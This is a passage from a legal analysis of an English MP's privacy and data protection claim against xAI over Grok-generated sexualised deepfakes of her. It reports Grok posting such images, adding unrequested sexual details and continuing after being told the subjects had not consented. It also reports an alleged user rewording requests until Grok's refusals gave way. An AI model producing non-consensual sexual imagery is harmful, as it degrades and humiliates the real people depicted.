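But English judges have been reluctant to accept the whole idea. Moosavian notes that they have quoted the passage from *Reklos* in several photograph cases while repeatedly denying that English law contains a separate right to one's own image. The results have varied. In *Weller v Associated Newspapers* (2014), the children of the musician Paul Weller won damages over pictures of a family outing in Los Angeles. In *Stoute*, a wealthy couple photographed on a public beach failed to get an injunction. Moosavian also says that treating a person's image as something close to property is "by no means unproblematic".

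One problem is that a right to control one's image would cover far too much. It would apply to the caricature of Asato in a kitchen as well as to the video, and probably to most satirical deepfakes of politicians. A judge who adopted it would then have to decide which images were unlawful almost entirely by weighing privacy against free expression. English courts can develop the law in small steps, and a judge seems more likely to rely on *Reklos* for sexual images only, alongside the cases on false information.

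### The bikini images

The objection to protecting these pictures is that swimwear is not secret, since people wear bikinis on public beaches. A judge may refuse to stop a newspaper from printing real beach photographs, as in *Stoute*, and a fake picture might seem to deserve even less protection.

However, a woman on a beach has chosen what to wear and who is likely to see her. In *Campbell*, Lord Hoffmann discussed *Peck v United Kingdom* (2003), in which television programmes had broadcast security camera footage of a man at an embarrassing moment in a public street. The man won in Strasbourg because far more people saw him than he could have foreseen when he went out. Lord Hoffmann concluded that publishing a picture of someone in a humiliating situation may infringe their privacy even if they were in public. xAI can say that Asato was never in the situation, but it would be strange if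 a woman who really had been in the street could complain more strongly about strangers looking at her in her underwear or swimwear.

Some of the *Murray* circumstances clearly favour Asato. She had not consented, and she said so in a post on 12 January. Carter-Ruck suggests in its note that telling people how much the privacy of one's images matters can help establish a reasonable expectation of privacy, which strengthens her position on any pictures users made after that post. The purpose of the pictures also favours her. According to Tech Times UK, some of them exaggerated her breasts. This is good evidence that they were meant to sexualise her, though xAI might call it a sign that they are unreal.

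Other circumstances that courts consider hardly fit a fake image. The questions of what Asato was doing and where have no answer, because the image does not show anything she did. Moosavian makes a similar point about how the information reached the publisher, a question that judges designed with tabloid newspapers in mind. Here the information did not exist until Grok produced it.

Asato can draw an analogy with criminal law. Since January 2024 it has been an offence to share, without a person's consent, a picture that shows or appears to show them in an intimate state. Peykova explains that this includes computer-altered pictures that look like photographs, and she thinks it could cover an edit that puts a woman in her underwear. Parliament evidently thought that a fake could harm its subject much as a real photograph does. The analogy is weaker for an image of someone in a bikini, which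 may not count as an intimate state, and a criminal statute does not determine the outcome of a civil claim.

If Asato gets past this stage, her privacy should fairly easily outweigh freedom of expression. In *Campbell*, Lord Hoffmann said the public may have a legitimate interest in learning that a politician had a sexual relationship with somebody she appointed to office, but that adding intimate photographs would be "too intrusive and demeaning". If a newspaper cannot normally use real intimate photographs to illustrate a true and important story, a user has a weak claim to publish invented ones that illustrate no story. Moosavian adds that courts have regularly rejected tabloid publishers' commercial arguments in such cases, and she expects a technology company making the same arguments to do no better.

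I think Asato has the better argument on the bikini images, mainly because they are not "implausible". But the press has not said whether any of them are among the images xAI left online, so the company may not be arguing that they are implausible.

### The assault video

The video contains no nudity, so Asato cannot rely simply on the cases about naked bodies, but she does not need to, because courts also treat sexual matters as private. The European Court of Human Rights described sexuality as a most intimate aspect of private life in *Dudgeon v United Kingdom* (1981), and Moosavian lists English cases in which judges have protected people against the release of real sexual footage. If the events in the video had been real, nobody would doubt that they were private. English law also gives people who report sexual offences anonymity for life.

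xAI could still say that the events were not real. But the comparison with *Quigley* is much closer here than it is for a bikini picture, because the video, like the novella, puts an identifiable person into an invented sexual scene. It is also more realistic than any novella, because it started from Asato's actual face, clothes and surroundings in the television interview. A viewer may know perfectly well that men did not drug her in a television studio and still see her as a victim afterwards. Lord Hoffmann wrote that the modern law protects, along with control over private information, "the right to the esteem and respect of other people". The phrase is broader than the test he went on to apply, and a judge might treat it as background. If it has any practical effect, though, it should have some in a case like this.

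There is no plausible free expression argument for the video. It does not comment on anything Asato has said or done as an MP, though it may have been meant to punish her for it. xAI also says the video broke the company's terms, which makes it awkward for xAI to defend the video's value. The video is Asato's strongest item unless the court decides that no fake image can ever be private information, in which case she will lose on the video and everything else.

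### The political images, and where satire begins

Some of the other pictures showed Asato with a swastika or a hammer and sickle. Another showed her in a kitchen, pregnant with quintuplets. xAI's defence is much more convincing for these pictures.

An MP's political opinions are public, and voters are entitled to discuss them. A user who adds a swastika to a picture of her is crudely saying that she is a fascist or behaves like one, and a user who adds a hammer and sickle is calling her a communist. Since users made both kinds of picture, it is hard to believe that anyone took either as news about her private beliefs. People have long insulted politicians in this way. In *Campbell*, Lord Nicholls said that the freedom to publish political information needs more protection than the freedom to publish information about a celebrity's drug habit, and Lord Hoffmann wrote that, unless some other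 legal right is involved, it does not matter "how trivial, spiteful or offensive the publication may be". Asato would probably fail at the first step on these pictures, since they do not seem to concern anything private.

The kitchen picture is a harder case. Pregnancy is highly private information, and under *McKennitt* a newspaper that falsely reported that Asato was expecting a baby could not defend itself by proving that she was not. But because of the quintuplets, viewers would take the picture as a joke about women who have careers in politics, not as a report about her health. A judge could find the joke sexist and still conclude that it contains no private information. Of the images described in the press, this one best fits xAI's words "fictitious and implausible".

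Claims Journal's account of the defence does not mention satire, but xAI may still raise it, because a judge who finds that Asato had a reasonable expectation of privacy must then consider freedom of expression. The obvious comparison is Mühl's painting, which also combined real heads with invented bodies and was far more explicit than Asato's pictures are reported to be. The European court still treated the painting as satire, which exaggerates and is meant to provoke. Politicians have to tolerate more satire than other people do.

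Grok's images of Asato differ from Mühl's painting in important ways. Mühl's bodies were crude and unrealistic, and black bars covered some of the subjects' eyes, whereas Grok's pictures look like photographs. The painting showed dozens of public figures as part of an artwork, but users singled Asato out in the days after she complained about this practice. Three of the seven judges would have upheld the ban even on Mühl's painting.

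Moosavian thinks that sexual deepfakes cannot credibly count as satire, particularly when they mislead people about whether something happened. I would put less weight on deception. Many of the people who saw the bikini pictures could also see the request that produced them, so xAI may well prove that few were misled, but that would not make the pictures any more satirical. A better test is whether the picture makes a point about the MP's public role and whether it needs her body to make it. The video fails this test completely, while the swastika passes and the kitchen picture probably does too, though its point is a poor one.

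The bikini pictures are the difficult case for this test, because a user could claim to be mocking Asato's campaign against them. Peykova notes that Musk responded to critics in January by posting a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. That was a comment of a sort on the same controversy, but he used his own body. Someone who wants to say that Asato is making a fuss about nothing can say so in words, and making a bikini picture of her humiliates her without adding to the argument. If a user had put a swastika on the bikini, the political symbol should not justify the rest of the picture.

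Being an MP therefore weakens Asato's claim to privacy on some subjects and barely affects it on others. Lord Hoffmann rejected the idea that a person who seeks publicity about one part of her life gives up privacy in the rest. In *Campbell*, the press could correct the record because the model had lied about drugs. That exception does not cover a fake picture of Asato in a bikini, because the picture does not correct anything she has told the public.

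### Why she has not sued for defamation or harassment

Peykova lists several other claims a victim might bring against the individuals responsible for a deepfake, including defamation, harassment, malicious falsehood and copyright infringement. Press reports do not explain why Asato's lawyers chose only privacy and data protection.

Defamation protects reputation, so a claimant has to show that a publication made people think less of her and caused serious harm, or was likely to. Whether she can show this depends on what viewers would take the publication to mean. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* sued over pictures in a Sunday newspaper that put their faces on nearly naked bodies in sexual poses. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had produced the pictures without the actors' knowledge. The House of Lords dismissed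 the claim because anyone who read the whole article would realise that the actors had not posed for them. On that reasoning, the point that an image is "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible" could be a complete answer to a defamation claim, though it is only an argument against a privacy claim. Defamation might fit the swastika picture better than privacy, but xAI could reply that viewers would see the picture as an expression of opinion.

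Harassment requires a course of conduct, which means at least two incidents when there is one victim, so it suits claims against a persistent individual. 5 Essex's *The Data Brief* describes a case in which one person repeatedly demanded money and threatened to release naked photographs, and the judge considered both harassment and misuse of private information. A harassment claim can also fail where a privacy claim has merit. In the trial that Carter-Ruck discusses, the judge found that showing private images even within a family was on its face a breach of privacy, but dismissed the harassment claim. Various users requested the pictures of Asato, and some may have asked only once. She could try to treat all of @grok's replies as a single course of conduct by xAI, but she would have to show that the company knew, or ought to have known, that it was harassing her in particular.

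## Whether the user or the developer commits the wrong

Even if a judge accepts that some of the images contain Asato's private information, Asato must still show that xAI is responsible for misusing it. English law gives her two ways to do this. She can argue that xAI committed the wrong itself, because its software made the pictures and its account published them. Or she can argue that the user committed the wrong and xAI is liable as an accessory, because it procured the wrong or joined in it.

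A finding against a user would not clear xAI, because both can be liable for the same harm. The victim could then recover the whole amount from either, and whichever paid could ask a court to make the other contribute. The Next Web noted that deepfake victims have tended to pursue the individuals who made or shared the material, whereas Asato is testing whether the developer is directly liable.

### Making and publishing the pictures

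A defendant is directly liable for misuse of private information only if it does something with the information. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), hackers had broken into the systems of the company behind Currys PC World, and a customer sued the company over its poor security. The High Court threw out the privacy part of the claim because the hackers, not the company, had misused the customer's details. The judge accepted that a company can misuse information by accident, but it has to use the information in some way, and failing to stop somebody else from misusing it is not enough.

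This affects how Asato should put her case, because a complaint that xAI should have installed better filters sounds a lot like the one in *Warren*, while a complaint that xAI made a picture of her and posted it does not.

xAI can reply that nobody at the company chose to make any of these pictures, and it has an English case to cite. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), a distance-learning company sued Google for defamation over a short extract of text in its search results. The judge decided that Google had not published the extract, because its software produced it automatically and Google did not control what people searched for. xAI makes a similar point when it says, in answer to the data protection claim, that it did not determine what users' prompts contained.

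However, Google's extract repeated words that someone else had already put on a website, and only the person who searched saw it. Grok made a new picture and posted it publicly from its own account. The comparison would be much closer if Grok had only linked to an existing fake. When Asato sued, English judges had not decided whether a company publishes the images its generator makes, although German courts have begun to rule on chatbots' false statements.

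### What the High Court said about Stability AI

The closest English decision on image generators is Getty Images v Stability AI, which the High Court decided in November 2025. Getty, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability, the developer of the image model Stable Diffusion. Some of the model's pictures carried distorted copies of Getty's watermarks because Stability had trained it on watermarked photographs. A company infringes a trade mark only if the company itself uses the mark, so Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had to decide whether Stability or the user was responsible for the watermarks.

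Stability relied on cases in which European judges had cleared online intermediaries. They held that Google did not use a trade mark when advertisers paid to appear beside searches for it, that eBay did not use the marks in its sellers' listings, and that Amazon did not use a perfume brand by storing bottles for another seller. Under these cases, a company uses a mark only if it plays an active part and has some direct or indirect control over the act. Creating the technical conditions for somebody else's use is not enough.

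Smith decided that Stability had done more. It had trained the later versions of the model, could have removed watermarked pictures from the training data, and offered the model to the public. Stability's barrister first said that the user was completely in control, then accepted under questioning that this was an overstatement. Smith also accepted the evidence of an expert witness, Professor Farid, that a person painting in Adobe Photoshop places every pixel, while a person using an image model pushes a button and loses control over what comes out. Smith thought that calling the model a tool was fair in simple terms but "not a complete description".

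Several of Smith's findings fit Grok well. She found that Stability had more control when people used the model through Stability's own services than when they downloaded it and ran it themselves, and people use Grok through xAI's service. Stability also scanned prompts for celebrities' names, changed some of those prompts, and filtered finished pictures before releasing them. Smith took the filtering into account when she decided that Stability was partly responsible for the output. xAI's rewriting of prompts, and even its filters, could count against it in the same way. She added that Stability would have had control over the images even if users had read and remembered terms that made them wholly responsible.

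xAI's lawyers will point to a different passage. Users of Stable Diffusion did not want watermarks, which spoil a picture, and this mattered a great deal to the judge. Stability had reminded her that Getty's own lawyers once told the Court of Appeal that users who prompt a model for child abuse imagery commit the offence, and Stability does not. Smith agreed, but said that watermarks were obviously different because they can appear when the user has not asked for them. Whether people see an image as the user's responsibility may depend, in her view, on whether the user deliberately set out to get it.

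This passage helps xAI with the pictures of Asato in a bikini, because the people who asked Grok for them wanted what they got. It helps much less with the video details that, according to Asato, no user requested, because those are more like a watermark.

Neither side can rely very heavily on the decision, because it concerned trade marks, which tell buyers which business goods or services come from, rather than privacy. Smith had to consider what an average consumer would make of the watermark, and whether it formed part of Stability's own commercial communication. A judge in a privacy claim considers neither question. A man who posts an intimate picture of a former partner misuses her private information even if he earns nothing from it and no viewer connects it with a business. Smith's reasoning about control is more likely to apply to Asato's claim, but it rested on evidence about Stable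 Diffusion, and Asato would need similar evidence about Grok.

In the Getty judgment, Smith rejected the argument that users were wholly responsible, but only for watermarks that older versions of the model had produced. Getty therefore goes too far in saying that the judgment confirms that responsibility lies with the model provider and not the user. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025), a law firm's note, reports Getty's statement and calls the decision very fact-specific.

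The appeal is about a different issue, whether an AI model can be an "infringing copy" of the pictures used to train it. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on that copyright question on 16 December in a short ruling, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). In the same ruling, she refused to let Stability challenge the trade mark findings because she saw no real prospect of success. Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly, as the intellectual property blog The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* pointed out. HLC's tracker of AI litigation lists the case as awaiting appeal and mentions only Getty's permission.

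### Selling a machine that some buyers will misuse

If a judge decides that the users committed the wrong, Asato will have to rely on the law on accessories, and the leading case on supplying equipment favours xAI. In the 1980s the electronics company Amstrad sold a hi-fi with two cassette decks that could copy tapes at high speed. It was obvious that many buyers would copy music unlawfully. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), the House of Lords decided that Amstrad was not liable. The machine had lawful as well as unlawful uses, buyers chose how to use it, and Amstrad did not claim to give them permission to copy records, even though it gave them the power to do so.

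Lord Templeman explained that a defendant is generally liable for procuring an infringement only if it induced a particular person to commit a particular infringement. Advertising to the public at large was not enough, although he criticised Amstrad's adverts.

Grok also has many lawful uses, and the encouragement to misuse it was general. Musk called Grok's picture of him in a bikini "perfect", and Mike Masnick thinks this promoted the trend (*xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, Techdirt, 2026). He may be right, but a judge who followed *Amstrad* would want evidence that the comment persuaded a particular user to make a picture of Asato. Amstrad also printed a copyright warning in its advertising, and xAI can similarly point to its rules for users, which forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons".

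Amstrad's involvement ended when it sold the hi-fi. It had no say in what buyers did at home, and Lord Templeman gave weight to that. xAI's software, by contrast, receives every request, can refuse it, and makes the picture itself. In *Twentieth Century Fox v Newzbin* (2010), the High Court declined to apply *Amstrad* to Newzbin, which also stayed involved with its users. Its members' website sorted links to films by category and gave members a tool for collecting the pieces of each film. The judge held Newzbin jointly liable for its members' copying. But he also found that it had set up the site to help people get pirated films. Asato could not easily say that xAI built Grok to produce sexual pictures of people who had not consented.

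### Whether xAI and the user shared a plan

A defendant can also be an accessory by helping with a shared plan, even without persuading anyone. In 2010, activists on a ship belonging to the American conservation group Sea Shepherd attacked a Maltese company's fish cages and released the bluefin tuna inside. The company also sued the group's British charity because it had helped raise about £1,700 for the campaign. In *Fish and Fish v Sea Shepherd UK* (2015), the Supreme Court decided by three to two that the charity's contribution was too small to make it liable.

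The judges set three conditions for this kind of liability:

- the defendant helped another person to do the act, and the help was more than trivial;
- the defendant gave the help as part of a common design, meaning that both intended the act to happen;
- the act was a civil wrong against the claimant.

xAI clearly meets the condition about help, since the users could not have made these pictures through Grok without it. The third depends on the privacy arguments. The dispute would be about common design, because making an act easier is not the same as intending it. xAI can say that it wanted Grok to answer requests for pictures in general, and that its rules prohibited this kind. Asato can say that a judge should infer the company's intentions from what it built. If its instructions to the language model left out the rule against undressing real people that appeared in its terms for users,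 she could argue that the company never seriously meant to enforce that rule. That might persuade a judge that xAI was indifferent to what users did, which still falls short of a shared plan.

### What xAI would have to know

To be liable as an accessory, a person must also know the essential facts that make the other person's act wrongful. Lord Leggatt set out this rule in the UK Supreme Court's *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024), and it applies both to people who procure a wrong and to people who join in a common design. Kashif and Bushra Ahmed were directors of a company that sold clothes with a "Santa Monica Polo Club" logo, which was too similar to the "Beverly Hills Polo Club" trade mark. The company was liable whether or not it knew this, because trade mark infringement does not require knowledge. The lower courts had held the Ahmeds jointly liable on the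 same basis, but the Supreme Court held that they could not be liable as accessories without knowing the essential facts.

The essential facts would presumably include that Asato was a real person, that the pictures sexualised her, and that she had not consented. xAI must have known by 11 January that users were making such pictures of large numbers of women. But Amstrad also knew that large numbers of its customers would copy music, and that knowledge did not make it liable. Lord Leggatt referred to the facts that make "the act done" wrongful, which suggests that a defendant must know about the particular act.

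Asato's case is stronger for the later pictures. Her post of 12 January and the reports to X could establish xAI's knowledge for any pictures users made afterwards, but she would have to show that xAI knew what X's staff knew. For the earliest pictures, she could argue that xAI deliberately avoided finding out. English courts often treat a person as knowing the truth if they strongly suspected it and decided not to check.

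It is also unclear whether a company knows something that only its software has processed. Grok's language model handled the requests about Asato, so the information was in xAI's systems, but perhaps no employee read it. In early February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people after users had explicitly warned that the subjects did not consent, according to Claims Journal. If an illustrator employed by xAI had received that warning and drawn the picture anyway, a judge could easily treat the illustrator's knowledge as the company's. English courts normally decide what a company knows by looking at what its people know, and Asato would be asking them to also count what its software processed.

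It is therefore much harder for Asato to hold xAI liable as an accessory than as the direct wrongdoer. The user could even be the accessory. If xAI published a picture because a user asked for it, xAI committed the wrong and the user procured it.

### The Taskforce's statement on AI harms

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports, published general guidance for English lawyers on 7 July 2026 in its final *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*. The senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs the Taskforce, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, but judges may take it seriously. In 2019 the Taskforce published its reasoning on whether cryptocurrency is property, and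 a High Court judge adopted it within weeks.

The statement will probably not settle much in Asato's case, because it is about non-deliberate harm. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* gives the example of a person who loses out because of a chatbot's mistake. The people who asked Grok to undress Asato did so deliberately. 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published* lists negligence, deceit and defamation among the statement's subjects but does not mention privacy, although the list is not exhaustive.

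xAI could cite the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the line, which Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reported. Grok is a general-purpose system, but this harm was hardly unforeseeable. Users had been making such pictures in huge numbers for about two weeks before anyone targeted Asato. According to the same report, the Taskforce also thinks that a business cannot escape responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information. That slightly favours Asato, if a judge is willing to treat a false picture like a false statement.

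The Taskforce consulted on a draft in January and February 2026, while the scandal over Grok's images was in the news. Its position hardly changed afterwards, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The Taskforce expects judges to deal with most AI harms under the existing law of contract and civil wrongs. Asato is also asking the court to apply existing law, but to a kind of harm that the Taskforce did not set out to cover.

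### A neutral tool or an architect

xAI has explained its own view of responsibility most fully in an American case. On 14 July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) reported that the company accuses him of breaking its terms of service by using Grok to create child sexual abuse material. In the complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* quoted it.

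xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities. It says that Grok refused his requests and that he kept changing them until he got round the safeguards. Harwood had not publicly responded when The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* described the complaint, and no court has tested these allegations.

If they are true, they make a fairly good case for blaming Harwood, but they do not show that Grok is neutral. A neutral tool does whatever its user wants, as Amstrad's hi-fi did when it copied any tape. xAI itself says that Grok refused some requests because they broke rules the company had written. xAI also told the Texas court that it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the American centre for missing and exploited children in 2026. xAI cites those figures to show that it takes abuse seriously, but they also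 show that it can see a good deal of what its users do.

The story about Harwood also doesn't obviously fit the people who made pictures of Asato. Most of the requests in January were short and simple, and press reports of xAI's English defence do not mention any user tricking Grok into producing her picture.

Asato argues that xAI is responsible for Grok's design, even though users request the images. Her lawyers' central principle, which Slaughter and May quoted in June, is that "AI developers must answer for the way that they design their tools". In a statement on filing her claim, which Computer Weekly quoted, Asato said that Grok's ability to make these images was "not an accident, nor misuse" but a design choice.

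The comparison with an architect explains how a company can be responsible for a picture that none of its employees asked for, but it is also imperfect. Architects are liable for leaks and collapses, but not usually for what tenants do in the building. Their liability comes from contract and negligence, and Asato relies on neither. An architect has also normally finished work before anyone moves in, whereas xAI's software was involved every time a user asked for a picture. A closer comparison might be a portrait painter who takes orders from strangers and hangs each finished picture in the street. The customer chooses the subject, but most people wouldn't call the painter a neutral tool, because the painter makes and displays the picture.

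### Who supplied the details

Suppose a user attaches a photograph of Asato and describes a sexual picture of her down to the pose, clothes and lighting, and Grok produces exactly that. The tool comparison is most convincing here, because the user supplied the idea and all the details. The architect comparison is weak, because the design led to nothing unexpected.

xAI may be directly liable if Grok posts the picture, even if the user gave detailed instructions for it. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter word for word is still responsible for publishing it, along with the reader. The instructions would matter more if Grok had returned the picture privately, as it does in the app, and left the user to decide whether to post it. The user would then be the publisher, and Asato would have to argue that making the picture was itself a misuse of her information, or that xAI was an accessory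 to the user's posting it.

Suppose a user asks for a picture of Asato giving a speech, and Grok posts one in which she is undressed. The user did not ask for a sexual picture and has probably done nothing wrong. If so, xAI cannot be an accessory, and Asato has to show that it is directly liable. She would have a good chance, because the undressing came from a system that xAI trained and instructed. xAI could say that it never intended this, but under *Warren* an unintentional use can still be misuse. The architect comparison fits this case well because the fault is in the design.

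Most real requests were somewhere between these two. A user who types "put her in a bikini" leaves the body, the pose and almost everything else to the software. But the user has already decided to sexualise a real woman without asking her, which is what Asato objects to most. Unrequested details therefore strengthen her case about the video far more than her case about an ordinary bikini picture. For the bikini pictures, she would do better to rely on Grok having published them.

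### Why xAI's terms do not bind the person in the picture

In the Harwood case, xAI also relies on an indemnity clause in its terms of service, under which users promise to cover the company's losses. As Techdirt explains, xAI wants Harwood to cover whatever it may have to pay his alleged victims if they sue the company.

An indemnity of this kind only settles who bears the cost between xAI and the user. Their contract cannot take away somebody else's right to sue. If Asato won, xAI would have to pay her first and could then try to recover the money from the users, though few of them could probably afford it. The clause also fits poorly with the claim that Grok is a neutral tool, because xAI would need an indemnity only if a court might hold it liable for what users do.

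Many of the people in the pictures have accounts themselves, which complicates the question. Asato posts on X. In an American lawsuit over deepfakes, KQED reported a dispute about whether the plaintiffs had agreed to user terms that include a clause about Texas. Their lawyers say the company has not shown that the plaintiffs agreed to the terms, some of which changed during the lawsuit. One plaintiff opened his account in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later versions.

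Press reports do not say that xAI has tried anything similar against Asato. Even if she had accepted an indemnity when she opened an account, it would naturally cover her own use of the service, not strangers' use of it against her.

### Why suing the users is hard

Asato could in principle sue the people who typed the requests, but she would first have to identify them, and many people on X use invented names. An English court can order a company that was involved in somebody's wrongdoing, even innocently, to reveal that person's identity. Lawyers call this a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a 1974 case. The claimant usually has to pay the company's costs of complying, and the company may hold no more than an email address. xAI's allegations against Harwood suggest that a determined user can open several accounts under false names.

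The users who targeted Asato may be easier to trace than most. X may have their billing details if it had already limited image creation to paying customers by 11 January. Getting those details could still be slow. Techdirt describes an American lawsuit in which a young woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abusive images of her. She says that xAI did not respond when police asked for the images and for internet address records that could have quickly identified him.

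A claimant who cannot identify anyone may sue "persons unknown", whom the court papers describe by what they did. This can produce an order that other people must respect once they know about it, but it does not help the claimant collect damages. Asato would also face a separate dispute with each user she identified, perhaps over a single picture, and some users may live abroad. No user could delete what @grok had posted or change how Grok responds to the next request about her.

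## Whether xAI is responsible for the personal data in the images

Data protection law gives Asato a second basis for suing xAI, and it doesn't require her to show that the company exposed a secret or joined in a user's plan. The law puts duties on whoever decides why and how to use somebody's personal data, and more than one party can owe those duties. A company can also break them by failing to protect the data from other people. In *Warren*, the customer's privacy claim failed because hackers had taken the data, but the company did not ask the judge to throw out the data protection claim about its poor security.

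Asato's lawyers say no case has applied data protection and privacy law to an AI developer in this way, as GDN Online reported in July. The judge will therefore have to reason from cases about search engines, websites and pension letters.

Many of those cases come from the EU Court of Justice, because the UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. A High Court judge must normally follow the EU court's decisions from before the end of 2020, although the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from them. Judges may consider later EU decisions but do not have to follow them.

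### A fake picture as personal data

The Data Protection Act 2018 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living individual. Asato is easy to identify because the pictures reproduce her face, so xAI could only dispute whether an invented picture is information that relates to her.

The EU court gave "relating to" a wide meaning in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court decided that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because information relates to a person if any one of its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A sexualised picture of Asato is linked to her in all three ways, because it shows her face, was apparently made to humiliate her and causes her distress.

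It matters even less in data protection law than in privacy law that the pictures are false. The UK GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected, which would make no sense if it did not cover false information. xAI could reasonably distinguish fiction from error, since a wrong date of birth in a database is meant as a fact about a real person, while a cartoon may not be meant as fact at all. But the distinction would not help xAI much, because Grok started from real material. Asato's television interview is plainly her personal data, however the video that Grok made from it is classified.

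The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), already treats such pictures as covered by data protection law. In a statement of 3 February, the ICO (2026) gave "the creation or use of synthetic or manipulated imagery involving real individuals" as an example of high-risk processing. Its view does not bind a judge, but it would be surprising if a court decided that a lifelike picture of a named MP was not her personal data.

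This ground therefore covers some pictures that a privacy claim probably doesn't. The caricature of Asato in a kitchen may contain no private information, but it shows her face, as do the pictures with a swastika or a hammer and sickle.

xAI would need a different kind of protection for those. The 2018 Act relaxes many of the rules for journalism, academic work, art and literature, so a newspaper does not need a minister's permission to print a cartoon. But a controller who relies on this exemption must reasonably believe that publication would be in the public interest. A newspaper editor who chose the cartoon can give evidence of such a belief. xAI may struggle to do so if nobody at the company saw the pictures before Grok posted them. It could still argue that the court must interpret the rules in a way that respects freedom of expression, and for the political pictures that argument would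 probably have some success.

### Processing that no person carried out

Article 4 of the UK GDPR defines processing as any operation performed on personal data, such as collecting, altering, retrieving, using or disseminating it. These examples cover most of what Grok did with photographs of Asato.

The definition covers automated operations and does not require anybody to look at the data. Asato therefore avoids one of the hardest questions in the accessory argument, which is whether a company knows about something that only its software has handled. Nor can xAI defeat the claim by proving that no employee chose to make a picture of her.

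Training also counts as processing, since xAI has to collect and copy photographs first. Lawyers disagree about whether the finished model still contains any personal data. In the Getty case, Smith found that Stable Diffusion does not store its training images, which would help xAI if the same is true of Grok. But Asato's complaint about the January images does not depend on this, because altering her photograph and posting the result both count as processing, whatever the model contains.

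### Who decides the purposes and means

A controller is whoever, "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of the processing. A processor only handles data on a controller's behalf and has far fewer duties. A payroll company that calculates wages from an employer's spreadsheet is typically a processor, because it does not decide whom to pay or why.

xAI says it did not breach Asato's data protection rights, one reason being that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", as Claims Journal quoted the defence. The argument presumably goes like this. The user picked Asato, decided to sexualise her and told Grok to do it, so the purpose of the processing was the user's. xAI supplied a machine that did as the user asked, much as a print shop puts a customer's photograph on a mug.

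However, the definition is based on who decided why and how to process the data, and it does not mention the content of anyone's instructions. A company can make those decisions without choosing what its customers type.

Google made a similar argument in *Google Spain* (2014) and lost. When people searched for Mario Costeja González, Google showed them newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay his debts. Google said it did not distinguish personal data from anything else on the web and had no control over what newspapers published. One of the court's legal advisers largely agreed, but the judges decided that Google was the controller of the personal data it collected and displayed, because it determined the purposes and means of running its search engine. The list of results about González appeared only when somebody typed his name, and Google had as little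 control over that as xAI had over its users' prompts.

xAI can point to a difference. A search engine copies and indexes the web before anyone types anything, whereas Grok may do nothing to a particular photograph until a user asks. The pictures of Asato would not exist without the people who requested them, while the newspaper notices existed without Google.

The result therefore depends a good deal on how a judge describes the purpose. It could be described as the user's purpose, which was to humiliate Asato, or as xAI's, which was to answer requests for pictures so that people would keep using Grok and pay for it. Both descriptions are accurate, and the words "jointly with others" allow a judge to accept both.

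In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU court explained how to divide responsibility for personal data. A German clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook as soon as the page loaded, even if they never clicked it and had no Facebook account. The court decided that the retailer was a joint controller for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, because it had chosen to install the button and benefited from the publicity. But the retailer was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. *Fashion ID*, like *Google Spain*, binds the High Court, which must therefore look at each operation separately.

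The ICO takes much the same approach to generative AI. In a 2024 consultation, it said that each party's role depends on what it decides at each stage, from collecting training data to running the finished product. Developers had tended to describe themselves as processors when other businesses built services on their models. The ICO thought that a developer who keeps control of the model would often be a joint controller with the business using it, because both influence the processing. The consultation dealt with businesses as the developer's customers, not individuals typing requests on a social network. If anything, this difference weakens xAI's position, since a business that builds a service usually decides far more than a user who writes one line.

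### The test applied to each step

xAI's argument about prompts does not apply to training, because no user takes part in it. xAI chose what to train the model on, and it did so to build a product. Asato has other difficulties here. She has to show that xAI used her data for training, although that is likely for an MP who often appears on television and posts on X. She also has to connect the training to her distress. The model worked from a photograph or a piece of video, so it could probably have made much the same pictures if it had never seen her before.

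Finding the source photograph is the step most like *Google Spain*. If Grok searched the web or X for a picture of Asato, xAI had decided that its software should look for pictures of named people, and where. If the user attached the photograph, the user determined that step, and xAI would be a controller only for what its software did with the picture afterwards.

The rewritten request is itself personal data, since it describes what Asato should look like in the picture. The argument about users' prompts does not cover it. xAI might reply that it was only carrying out the user's wishes, as a print shop does when it adjusts the colours in a customer's photograph. European regulators let a processor decide minor technical matters itself, so the reply is convincing if the software added better lighting, but not if it added sexual details.

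Users have most influence over the generation step, because they choose the person and usually the theme. But xAI chose the model and decided which requests to refuse. It could have limited the tool to pictures of the user or of invented people. Deciding whose data a system may use, and for what, is much more than a technical detail. A judge applying *Fashion ID* would probably find that xAI and the user were joint controllers at this step, though this is where xAI has the best chance of persuading the court otherwise.

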